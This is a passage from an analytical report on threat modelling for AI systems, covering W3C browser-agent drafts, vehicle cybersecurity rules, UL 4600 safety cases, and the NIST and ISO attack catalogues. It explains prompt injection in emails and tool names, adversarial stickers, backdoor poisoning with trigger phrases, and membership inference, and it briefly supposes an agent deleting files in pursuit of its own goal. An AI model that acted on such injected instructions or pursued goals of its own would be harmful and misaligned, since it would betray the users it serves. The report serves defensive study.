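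A group that selects threats by their effect on the design will omit any threat it overlooked or didn't believe in, and the threat model will look complete without it. One paragraph of the June version makes this worse by stating that "a threat without a response is not actionable". The next paragraph partly corrects this by including threats for which the group still has to find a response. Including them is much better for learned systems. Otherwise, a group could leave out a serious failure just because nobody knows how to prevent it.

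### Threat models for AI in the browser

W3C groups have drafted two threat models for AI in the browser. Both were in the public repository of W3C's Threat Modeling Community Group in December 2025, but neither was finished. The group's draft charter limits it to non-normative reports.

Tom Jones edited the first, *AI in the Browser*, in October 2024. It deals mainly with proposed functions that let a website ask a language model on the user's device to write or summarise text. Their designers intended to forbid the use of personal information that didn't come through the function itself. Jones objects that the browser may not control the model, and that the user may have given the model personal information through other programs. A website could then request several versions of a text and learn about the user's preferences from them.

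In February 2025, Onofri (2025) asked the Security Interest Group to adopt Jones's draft. The draft describes seven threats, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. But it proposes only two responses: keep models with information about the user away from untrusted websites, and limit how much computing power each website may use. The first would limit the damage from prompt injection but not prevent the attack. Most of the threats have no response of their own, so the draft would not satisfy the mapping that W3C introduced in June 2026.

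Onofri began the second draft, *Agentic AI Web Browsers*, in September 2025. In a talk that month, *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers*, Onofri (2025) pointed out that agents, unlike ordinary software, may behave differently when given the same input twice and can't always tell legitimate input from malicious input. The draft gives an example of each of six standard types of security threat. In one, an email tells the agent to forward the user's most interesting messages to a stranger and then delete the evidence. The section on responses lists four general strategies followed by a placeholder, and the section on whether the group did a good job contains only a placeholder.

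All six examples involve somebody with bad intentions, so the draft does not yet cover an agent that causes harm on its own. In the closest example, a user misuses an agent and then blames it, and nobody can prove who started the harmful action because nobody kept proper logs. The missing logs would also make it hard to find out that an agent had acted without instructions.

In the guide's model of the Web, W3C notes that the "user" may be a script or an AI, but treats the user as a black box. That is reasonable for explaining TLS, but it makes the model little help with prompt injection, which happens inside that box.

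The most advanced example is the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, a draft interface that lets websites offer tools directly to AI agents. For example, an airline could offer a tool for booking seats so that the agent doesn't have to click through the airline's pages. WebMCP is not a W3C standard or on the path to becoming one. Paola Di Maio reported on a W3C mailing list that the security and privacy section of the February 2026 draft contained only a note linking to a separate document. W3C's guide recommends a separate document for long threat models, but it also recommends a summary in the specification, which the draft lacked.

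The group had done some of the analysis. Huang (2025), in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, assumed that an agent can act with the user's identity, may know the user's payment details and can see information from several websites. The last assumption complicates the Web's security model. W3C's *Threat Model for the Web* starts from the principle that websites that don't trust each other stay isolated unless the Web platform provides a controlled channel between them. An agent that reads a private message on one site and then fills in a form on another can carry information across that boundary by itself.

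Huang also described attacks through the tools, such as a malicious website offering a weather tool whose name contains an instruction to reveal the user's location. At a meeting in December 2025, according to minutes from W3C (2025), the chair noted that the document didn't yet cover the reverse, where an agent's input to a tool misleads the website. Huang wasn't sure this was WebMCP's concern, because it would require the website to run its own language model. W3C wants groups to record scoping questions like this, since somebody who runs such a website would want to know the answer.

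Browser makers acted before the reviews were complete. According to Di Maio, Chrome 146 already contained an early version of WebMCP that users could switch on. In June 2026, Google published advice to websites on securing their tools (Chrome for Developers, 2026). Minutes from 20 August show that W3C's Technical Architecture Group, one of the three groups the WebMCP team had asked for a review, had not yet delivered its response (W3C, 2026).

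### Whether companies should publish their threat models

W3C recommends that groups develop threat models in public unless they have a clear reason not to. Kohnfelder and Shostack want companies to do the same for their products, and argue in their November 2025 paper that publishing an existing threat model takes little extra effort.

One of their examples is a hospital choosing between two infusion pumps. One pump sends its logs only to the manufacturer's cloud, while the other lets the hospital choose where to store them. A published threat model would make this difference easy to see. If the manufacturer shares it only under a confidentiality agreement, the hospital can't use it to compare products before it starts buying. Software companies could benefit too, because an engineer who knows that a component already checks its input can leave out a second check where speed matters, or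 add a different one where security matters more.

Kohnfelder and Shostack reject the objection that publishing a threat model helps attackers. They argue that a threat model describes how a company has protected its product, not how to break in. If publishing it would help an attacker, the product probably has a real weakness, which the company should fix instead of hiding. They add that determined attackers work out this information for themselves. Iran presumably tried to keep its Natanz nuclear facility secret, but that didn't prevent the Stuxnet attack.

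Kohnfelder and Shostack concede that publishing a threat model can reveal a threat that the designers missed or a defence that doesn't work, and that either could help an attacker. They also accept that companies may remove trade secrets and private details first. They have seen only one situation in which disclosure was a real dilemma, when a company modelled the threats to a product after selling it and couldn't fix a weakness without breaking compatibility with older versions. Even then they would publish the threat model, so that customers know to upgrade.

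Their reply works well for weaknesses that a company can fix, but less well for prompt injection, because no developer can yet promise a complete fix. A company could publish the general threat, which attackers already know about, while withholding the specific wording that defeats its current defences. The Natanz example shows that secrecy can fail, but not how many attackers it delays or discourages. The objection is weakest for Web standards, because anyone can read the specification and look for weaknesses in it anyway.

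Kohnfelder and Shostack also point to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which from late 2027 will require manufacturers to include a cybersecurity risk assessment in their technical documentation. They call this tantamount to requiring public threat models, which is probably too strong. Under the passage they quote, a product must come with information about known or foreseeable circumstances that could create significant risks, and a manufacturer could provide that in a document much shorter than a threat model.

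Their position paper relies on precedents rather than measurements. Its examples include the phone-based COVID exposure notifications from Apple and Google, the file transfer program cURL, and Meta's system for privately processing WhatsApp messages with AI. They report that publication improved the discussion in each case, and that many objections to the COVID system concerned designs that people had only imagined. But they chose the examples without a formal survey, and Shostack co-wrote one of the documents. A comparison of attacks on similar products with and without public threat models would be much better evidence.

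## Vehicle safety rules with binding threat lists and graded prompts

W3C can only ask specification writers to consider threats, but vehicle regulators can keep a car off the market if its manufacturer doesn't. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's vehicle cybersecurity rule, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), lists threats that every manufacturer must cover. UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles, instead has hundreds of pages of prompts, graded from mandatory to recommended. The developer has to consider them and argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

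### The threat list in Regulation No. 155

Under type approval, a national authority examines one design, and the manufacturer can then sell every vehicle it builds to that design. Regulation No. 155 adds cybersecurity to the examination. It applies to cars, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit, a small computer that runs a function such as braking.

The list is in Annex 5, which has three parts. Part A lists 30 threats, with 67 examples of how they could come about. Part B lists measures for the vehicle, and Part C lists measures for systems outside it, such as the manufacturer's servers. UNECE makes the threat list binding, since the manufacturer's risk assessment must consider all the threats in Part A "as well as any other relevant risk".

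Most of the threats involve an attacker, but a few don't, such as an administrator sharing data by mistake or personal data staying in a car when its owner sells it.

The measures bind manufacturers too, though UNECE words many of them loosely:

| Threat in Part A | Measure in Part B |
|---|---|
| 4.1: somebody sends the vehicle forged messages | M10: the vehicle shall verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives |
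| 10.1: a virus on communication media infects the vehicle | M14: the manufacturer should consider measures against embedded viruses and malware |
| 12.1: somebody compromises over-the-air software updates | M16: the manufacturer shall use secure software update procedures |
| 28.1: software bugs create weaknesses | M23: the manufacturer shall follow best practices for development, and test with adequate coverage |

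M10 sets a goal and leaves the method open. M14 is only a "should", even though it appears in a binding annex. M16 does little more than require the opposite of the threat it addresses. An auditor can check that a manufacturer has update procedures, but has to judge whether they are secure.

### When a manufacturer may replace a listed measure

The manufacturer must implement every measure in Parts B and C that is relevant to the risks it has identified. If a listed measure is "not relevant or not sufficient for the risk identified", the manufacturer must make sure another appropriate measure is in place.

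A second exception covers older designs. If a listed measure is technically infeasible, the manufacturer may use another appropriate measure, but it must give the approval authority its feasibility assessment. For cars, lorries, buses and trailers, this exception applies only to approvals first issued before 1 July 2024 and their extensions. For motorcycles and similar vehicles, the date is 1 July 2029.

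UNECE does not require a separate document when a manufacturer replaces a measure because it is irrelevant or insufficient. The reasons have to be drawn from the general file, in which the manufacturer describes the risks it found, the measures it chose, how they address the risks, and its test results. UNECE explicitly requires a justification only when a manufacturer's cryptographic modules depart from consensus standards, in which case the manufacturer "shall justify their use".

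### A forged warning from another car

Suppose someone with a roadside transmitter sends a car a false radio message that the vehicle ahead is braking hard. If the car acts on the message by braking, the lorry behind may run into it. Such a false message is threat 4.1, and the matching measure is M10.

To meet M10, the manufacturer could have its cars ignore any message without a valid digital signature from a recognised source. It would record the risk and the measure in the file, and test the measure before applying for approval. The authority would read the file, and might send a test vehicle an unsigned message to see whether it brakes. Signatures don't help if the attacker has stolen a valid key from a real car, but Annex 5 lists key theft as a separate threat, with secure key storage as the measure.

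Threat 4.1 also covers forged satellite navigation signals, but M10 suits these less well because a car that relies on an unsigned signal has nothing to verify. The manufacturer of a new car can't claim that M10 is infeasible, so it would have to show that M10 is not relevant or not sufficient, and use another mitigation. For example, the car could compare the satellite position with its wheel speeds and camera images, and treat the position as unreliable when they don't match. Annex 5 suggests this kind of cross-check for a different threat, the falsification of driving data.

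### What the approval authority can refuse

The authority first checks that the manufacturer has processes for finding, treating and monitoring cybersecurity risks, and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. For each vehicle type, the authority or a test organisation acting for it then checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a real vehicle, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer rated high.

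UNECE obliges the authority to refuse approval if the manufacturer:

- did not consider every threat in Part A
- did not protect the vehicle against a risk it had identified, or left out proportionate measures
- did not test its measures well enough
- gave the authority too little information to judge the vehicle's security

An auditor can check the first ground against the list. The others depend on words such as "proportionate" and "sufficient", so the authority can reject the manufacturer's reasoning for its content as well as for gaps. After the sale, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its measures still work, and the authority can withdraw the certificate if the report is inadequate.

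Different countries could interpret "sufficient" differently, so before an authority grants its first approval, it must share its assessment methods with the other authorities, which have 14 days to comment. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes working papers on vehicle rules, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed in May 2026 that the authority approving a vehicle must also be the one that certified the manufacturer's processes. In comments submitted in April, the UK had warned of "huge consequences" for manufacturers that use several authorities.

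### How a safety case works

UL 4600 dates from April 2020. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit standards organisation, developed it with the company Edge Case Research after a self-driving Uber prototype killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The third and current edition extended the standard to driverless lorries in March 2023 (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

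UL wanted a standard for products that contain machine learning, and in comments to NIST UL explained that its usual prescriptive approach was not practical for them. It therefore sets rules for the developer's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in slides for a mine safety partnership, break a safety case into three parts and match each to a question:

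1. Claims: "What does safe mean?"
2. Arguments: "Why do we think it's safe?"
3. Evidence: "Where's the data?"

UL (2023) gives the example of a vehicle whose developer has excluded snow from its operational design domain, the set of conditions it is designed to drive in. The developer still has to account for snow because it may fall unexpectedly during a trip. The developer argues that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane, and that unexpected snow is so rare in the city where it operates that the extra risk from an occasional stop is acceptable.

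Suppose, for illustration, that the fleet makes a million trips a year and 20 of them run into unexpected snow. If one stop in 1,000 leads to a collision, the developer can expect 20 × 1/1,000 = 0.02 collisions a year from this cause, or one in 50 years. Weather records support the estimate of 20 trips, and tests and traffic data support the collision rate per stop. The developer then has to argue that one such collision in 50 years is acceptable.

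A reader can challenge each step separately, which is much of the reason for writing the argument out. Later experience can also show that a step was wrong. Under UL 4600, developers attach safety performance indicators to parts of the safety case, a practice that *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) also recommends for auditing AI. Here the indicator would be the number of stops in snow. If the fleet makes 200 such stops in its first winter, the estimate was too low by at least a factor of ten, and the developer has to revisit the argument even if nobody has been hurt.

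### Prompts and their four grades

Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that each clause of the UL standard sets a requirement, followed by a list of prompts. Phil Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, calls the prompts "all the 'Did you think of that?' things to consider". They include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt.

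UL grades each prompt as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Judging by the names, a developer needs a much better reason to depart from a required prompt than from a recommended one. But UL expects the developer to consider every prompt, even those with low grades, and argue that the risk is acceptable.

A developer can consider a prompt without building a vehicle that can cope with it. It may exclude unpaved roads, for example, but it then has to argue that the exclusion is safe, not just write "not applicable". In UL's example, this means showing that the company will quickly spot roads that have temporarily lost their markings during resurfacing.

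Under one highly recommended prompt, the developer adds up the risks of the whole vehicle and its supporting systems. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the reason is that acceptability under UL 4600 depends on the total risk, not on each risk alone. A developer who accepts 100 separate causes of a collision, each expected once in 50 years, has accepted an average of two collisions a year. That total could go unnoticed if a table listed each cause separately as low risk.

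The examples and pitfalls record what other engineers have learned. One describes a crowd that has spilled into the street at a fire, with hoses across the road, dead traffic lights and injured people trying to hail a driverless taxi. A developer could easily overlook such a scene, and a general instruction to "consider emergencies" would be less likely to bring it to mind. UL describes the lists as non-exhaustive and expects developers to add to them.

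### The prompts on machine learning

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) examines the sections of UL 4600 on sensing, perception and machine learning. It uses the public draft of December 2019 (UL, 2019), which is nearly identical to the first edition. Under the draft, the developer must support the claim that the vehicle's perception of its surroundings performs acceptably with at least the false negative rate (how often the system misses a real object) and the false positive rate (how often it detects an object that isn't there). The developer may add other relevant measurements.

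Both rates are necessary because a developer can improve one by making the other worse. A more sensitive detector misses fewer pedestrians, but it also brakes more often for objects that aren't there, and the car behind may not stop in time. UL does not prescribe how to test perception, so the developer must choose the tests and argue that the results are good enough.

The average can also hide a serious failure. Suppose a developer tests its detector on 100,000 images of pedestrians, of whom 100 use wheelchairs. The detector misses 200 people, a false negative rate of 0.2%. But 50 of the people it missed use wheelchairs, so the rate for wheelchair users is 50%. Perhaps the training data contained hardly any wheelchairs. A developer who only wanted to fill in the two required figures would report 0.2%. But UL also requires developers to consider the effects of incomplete or biased training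 data, and a developer who took that seriously would break the results down by type of pedestrian.

These prompts suit a task with a checkable answer. A pedestrian was either there or not, so the developer can count the errors. When an AI agent has an open-ended task, people may disagree about which actions were errors.

### Who assesses the safety case

The unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, explains that experts within the development team carry out a substantive technical assessment of the safety case. An independent assessor then mainly audits whether the case is complete and whether a reader can trace its claims to the evidence. The assessor may be a company employee, though Koopman encourages companies to use an outside body.

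The difference matters when an argument is complete but wrong. Suppose the developer argues that a 0.2% miss rate is harmless because the camera takes many images a second, and the chance of missing the same pedestrian in three consecutive images is 0.002³, or 8 in a billion. The claim is supported by an argument and data, so it could pass an audit of completeness. But the calculation assumes that the misses are independent. If the detector missed a pedestrian because of a wheelchair or a dark coat, the wheelchair or coat will still be there in the next image. The team's own experts are best placed to notice this error, but they may have made the argument themselves.

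An assessor who did notice could object, since a safety case must be "valid" under UL's definition, but would have no agreed standard of safety to appeal to. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that whoever writes the safety case defines what "safe" means. UL does not cover how much risk society should accept. Developers could compare their vehicles with human drivers, but *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) found no consensus on how to do that.

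The public may never learn the result of an assessment, because a company that conforms gets no special certificate and doesn't have to publish its safety case or announce that it conforms. A bad assessment also doesn't by itself keep a vehicle off the road in the United States, where, according to UL Standards & Engagement, no mandatory federal regulations apply specifically to autonomous vehicles.

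### Experience with the two approaches

UNECE's list has changed slowly. GlobalAutoRegs records that the first amendment, in 2022, clarified transition dates. The second improved the explanations and examples for spoofing, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) shows that it passed in June 2023 with 35 votes and no opposition. Even an obvious correction can take years. Annex 5 has a table of measures for threats 30.1 to 30.3, such as the loss of data in a traffic accident, but Part A has no threat 30. Two industry associations, CLEPA and OICA, proposed deleting the table in October 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155*, but the January 2025 text still included it.

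The list also has gaps. UNECE requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers, but this doesn't cover a company that runs a fleet of driverless taxis, because the company is a customer. If somebody breaks into its control room, the vehicles may receive harmful commands from a trusted source. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in April 2026 the UK proposed dealing with this through Annex 5. No entry in Part A mentions machine learning either. The nearest entries concern interference with sensors, such as a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. A sticker on a stop sign can make the car's software misread the sign without interfering with the camera.

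Manufacturers must still consider attacks that aren't on the list as "any other relevant risk". An authority can refuse approval by pointing to the list if a manufacturer omits a listed threat, but to refuse it over an unlisted threat, the authority must first think of the threat and then show that it was relevant.

Binding rules can also create work that protects nobody. In May 2026 the UN's task force on vehicle cybersecurity proposed exempting manufacturers from further assessment of some added equipment, including unmodified domestic appliances that connect to the vehicle only for power. A coffee machine in a motorhome would presumably qualify. The manufacturer would still list the equipment in its application, which seems proportionate.

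UL 4600 has attracted a similar complaint about its length. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that people see how thick it is and assume they have to do everything in it. He replied that "you only have to do the stuff that matters". This is fair about the engineering, but the developer still has to consider each prompt to find out whether it matters and explain any exclusion, which takes a lot of writing for a 291-page standard.

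Others have asked whether 2020 was too early for a standard, since it might lock in outdated technology. According to the FAQ, UL's standard requires no particular technology, and updates should arrive every year or two. UL published new editions in 2022 and 2023, but the 2023 edition is still current in 2026. This delay matters less than it would for the UNECE rules, because developers have to go beyond UL's prompts anyway.

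Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving division, gave the most useful account from a developer. He said that nobody can design a vehicle to UL 4600, but that it forces a company to structure its safety argument. His division had published its own safety case framework in 2019, before the standard came out, and he still expected any company that adopted UL 4600 to have work to do. Beuse is not a neutral witness, because he sat on the panel that approved the standard.

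For learned systems, UL's prompts are the better guide to what can go wrong, because they cover biased training data and perception errors that can occur without an attacker. UNECE has the stronger check, because an outside authority reads the manufacturer's reasons, tests the vehicle and can stop its sale. That strength comes much more from the authority's powers than from the fixed list. A government could give an authority the same power to refuse a safety case, if the authority had enough engineers who could spot a bad argument about whether misses are independent.

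## Catalogues of attacks on AI systems from NIST and ISO

A car maker has to consider every threat on UNECE's list. AI developers can draw on longer and more technical lists, but using them is voluntary. NIST, the US standards institute, published one of these lists, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in March 2025. The international bodies ISO and IEC published another, ISO/IEC 27090, in October 2026.

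Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way a system learns from data. Vassilev and colleagues leave out ordinary break-ins, such as stealing a server password, and failures without an attacker, such as a model that is inaccurate. They use "misaligned outputs" to mean outputs that an attacker causes, not misalignment of the model itself.

### How NIST describes an attack

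Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive AI, such as a spam filter, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. They then describe each attack in four ways:

- The stage is either training or deployment.
- The goal can be to stop other people from using the system (availability), to make it produce what the attacker wants (integrity), or to extract information (privacy). Generative AI adds misuse, in which the attacker gets round restrictions that the owner has placed on the system.
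- The capability is what the attacker can control, such as the training data, the model's parameters or the web pages a chatbot reads. Some attackers can only send queries.
- The knowledge ranges from everything about the system ("white-box") to next to nothing ("black-box"), with "gray-box" in between.

Here is how four attacks fit this scheme:

| Attack | Stage | Goal | Capability | Typical knowledge |
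|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a road sign (evasion) | Deployment | Integrity | Control of the input | White-box |
| A hidden trigger in training images (poisoning) | Training, then deployment | Integrity | Control of some training data and of the input | Varies |
| Finding out whether a patient's record was in the training data | Deployment | Privacy | Queries | Black-box |
| Hidden instructions in an email that an assistant reads | Deployment | Integrity and privacy | Control of something the system reads | Black-box |

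The scheme helps a designer see what a defence changes. For example, keeping the model's parameters secret reduces the attacker's knowledge but does nothing about an attacker who controls the training data. Most attacks have an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, so designers can refer to them exactly in a threat model.

### An example of each kind of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Researchers have misled a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs. An attacker who knows the model can treat this as an optimisation problem. If x is the image, f(x) is the model's label for it and t is the label the attacker wants, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ such that f(x + δ) = t.

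A tiny δ can be enough because a model adds up many small inputs. Suppose a very simple model scores an image of 10,000 pixels. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "stop sign" if the total is positive. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. A person would hardly notice, but the score falls by

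10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

An image that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2, so the model no longer classifies it as a stop sign. Attackers who don't know the model's weights can train their own model, attack it, and hope the same attack works on the real one. They can also query the real model repeatedly, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

A poisoning attack happens during training. In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The classifier learned to give the new label to any later image with the patch. This hidden reaction to a trigger is called a backdoor. The developer's usual tests won't find it, because the test images don't have the patch.

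Privacy attacks extract information from a model. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease, and an insurer wants to know whether a certain man was among them. Models tend to do better on records they trained on, so the insurer measures the model's error on his record. A common measure is the loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The insurer guesses that the man's record was in the training data if its loss is below the average for the training records, say 0.10. If p is 0.98, the loss is about 0.02, and the insurer guesses that it was. If p is 0.70, the loss is about 0.36, and the insurer guesses that it wasn't. These guesses can be wrong, since some records are easy for any model to predict.

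The main defence is differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise. In its pure form, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the designer chooses ε. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so the insurer learns almost nothing. But a small ε makes the model less accurate, and organisations often choose large values. The 2020 US Census used ε = 19.61, which in the pure form would allow a factor of more than 300 million. Actual protection may be much better than this worst case, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend also measuring it by attacking the model.

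The most distinctive attack on generative models is indirect prompt injection. For example, an attacker sends an email containing instructions for the AI assistant in the victim's email program. The assistant follows the instructions and sends similar emails to everyone in the victim's contact list, whose assistants may do the same. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. Attacks on databases have exploited a similar flaw for decades.

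### What NIST concedes about the defences

Cryptographers can prove some algorithms secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has such proofs for widely used learning algorithms. Developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may break them.

This has happened repeatedly with evasion. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting manipulated inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues got round 13 defences by tailoring their attacks to each one. Three approaches have held up better, but all have costs:

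- Adversarial training adds manipulated examples with their correct labels to the training data. It is expensive and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.
- Randomised smoothing classifies noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. It comes with a mathematical guarantee, but typically only for some inputs and for changes up to a certain size.
- Formal verification proves that no small change to an input can alter the answer. It is too slow for large networks.

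Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a generative model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. The result doesn't show that an attacker can find the prompt easily, and testing before release can still make attacks too difficult for many people.

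Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest that designers assume the model will produce malicious output if attackers can reach it. An email assistant could use one model that reads incoming mail but cannot send any, and another that sends mail but cannot see the raw text of incoming messages. The worm would then spread much less easily, even if it completely compromised the first model.

A company can't justify a design just by pointing to a defence in NIST's catalogue. It should also explain what kind of attacker it tested the defence against and what happens if the defence fails. It has to decide how much remaining risk to accept, because NIST doesn't recommend a level.

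### How 250 documents changed the description of poisoning

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker who poisons a language model controls a percentage of its training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assumed 0.1% in 2024. On this assumption, larger models look safer because they train on more text. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides text. To control 0.1% of them, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

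In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned or on the number of poisoned documents. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

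A poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, a trigger phrase, and several hundred tokens of gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as noticeable damage.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, about one six-hundredth of the share Zhang and colleagues assumed.

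The pattern held in other experiments. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and it made little difference whether they mixed these with 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

Suppose a developer's threat model had accepted the risk as remote because an attacker would need to plant 155,000 documents. The finding invalidates that reason, even though the developer's system has not changed. A binding rule could have become just as outdated. If a standard had limited untrusted sources to 0.1% of the training data, developers would have had to keep measuring a quantity that turned out to matter little. An informative description is easier to correct, though someone still has to correct it.

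Developers can also use the count to better judge their defences. If a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant about 25,000 to get 250 through. That would be a real obstacle, though much depends on whether the filter can recognise the documents. Random gibberish should be fairly easy to spot, but subtly insecure code would be harder.

The study has important limits. Making a model write gibberish isn't very useful to most attackers, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during training. More complicated behaviour, such as an agent that steals data only in certain circumstances, may take more documents. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch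 from English to German. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with the largest models in existence, so the figure of 250 documents may not hold for those.

In NIST's catalogue, published seven months before the poisoning study, Vassilev and colleagues warned that poisoning could be practical because it might need only a relatively small portion of the data. This partly anticipates the study's finding, but it still measures the poisoned data as a share of the total. Xander Davies co-wrote both the catalogue and the study. NIST planned to update the catalogue every year, according to the web page for its *Adversarial Machine Learning*, but the March 2025 edition was still current in autumn 2026. ETSI's AI security standard refers readers to an even older edition.

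### Whether real attackers resemble the ones in research

Critics of this research object that it assumes much more sophisticated attackers than companies meet. Apruzzese and colleagues made this objection in the title of a 2023 paper, "Real attackers don't compute gradients". (A gradient shows how to change each pixel to fool a model most efficiently.) In a case that Vassilev and colleagues summarise, Apruzzese's team examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing websites had marked as uncertain, and found 100 attempts to fool the detector. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

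Some other incidents in the catalogue were similarly crude and required no knowledge of a model's parameters. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, using methods such as wearing a mask or holding up a picture of somebody else. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Attackers also sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter.

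The phishing case is weaker evidence than it looks, because Apruzzese and colleagues took their samples from web pages the detector was uncertain about. A well-optimised attack would make the detector confidently wrong, so its page would not be among them. Their sample would therefore tend to contain clumsy attacks even if skilful ones were common.

Vassilev and colleagues defend strong assumptions as a way to test a system against the worst case. Researchers have repeatedly tested defences against weak attackers, and stronger attacks have soon broken those defences. White-box attacks are also more realistic than they sound, because anyone can download a model with openly published parameters, find a prompt that defeats it, and try that prompt on a commercial chatbot, where it sometimes works too.

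A company needs to consider both kinds of attacker. It should look at incidents to decide which threats to deal with this year, and would probably start with attacks that use wigs and blurred logos. To find out whether a defence will last, it should hire someone who knows how the defence works to try to break it.

### ISO/IEC 27090 and the change from "failures" to "compromises"

ISO/IEC (2026) published its catalogue, ISO/IEC 27090, on 14 October 2026 for organisations of any size that develop or use AI systems. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent commentary, work began in 2022 and the standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. It spends about a page on each, describing the attack, its possible effects on the organisation, and ways to detect and mitigate it. Another clause covers how the measures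 affect the threats and each other, and an annex maps the attacks to assets and to stages of the system's life.

ISO describes the standard as guidance, and its scope covers information and descriptions, not requirements. A company can use it to look for threats it has missed, but an auditor who needs requirements to check would have to use a standard such as ETSI's. The word "guidance" was in the draft's title but isn't in the final one, so a customer could easily think that a supplier who mentions the International Standard is claiming to have met requirements.

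The stated subject also changed, from "security threats and failures" in AI systems in the draft's abstract (ISO/IEC, 2025) to "threats and compromises" in the final title and scope. A compromise normally means that somebody has interfered with the system, so the new wording seems to leave out design flaws, bugs and misalignment unless an attacker exploits them.

If a coding agent deletes a customer's files because of instructions hidden in a web page, that is a compromise and falls within the scope of ISO/IEC 27090. If the agent misread its instructions or deleted the files in pursuit of its own goal, that is a failure and falls outside the scope. The result looks the same to the customer, who may not know the cause for weeks. An organisation that based its incident procedures on ISO/IEC 27090 alone would have advice for the first case but would have to improvise in the others.

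The change may simply have made the abstract match the text. According to ISO27001security, the published standard largely disregards accidental threats and insider threats. The neglect of insiders is stranger, because an employee who poisons the training data is a deliberate attacker. ISO27001security also says that the standard addresses attacks that concern the system's owner, not harm the system could do to users or third parties.

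*AI security standard 27090*, an ISO27001security post written while the standard was in its final draft, questions why the standard is so narrow but gives no firm answer. It says at least some of the missing topics were predictable in 2022, but concedes that it is extremely difficult to standardise anything in a field where risks change daily and a standard takes three years or more. This is a fair excuse for missing new attacks but a poor one for leaving out bugs, which engineers knew about long before 2022.

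### How voluntary guidance gains legal force

Vassilev and colleagues state that their guidance is voluntary and creates no legal standard, requirement or defence. But others can still give it legal force.

The simplest way to make a catalogue of attacks binding is through a contract. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model could require the supplier to explain how it has dealt with every numbered attack in NIST's catalogue. The supplier would then owe this duty to the hospital, but not to anyone else. The hospital would be wise to ask about other threats too, because NIST doesn't claim that its list is complete and leaves out accidents. Standards bodies can also copy guidance into documents with more authority. For example, prEN 18282 borrows definitions from the draft of ISO/IEC 27090.

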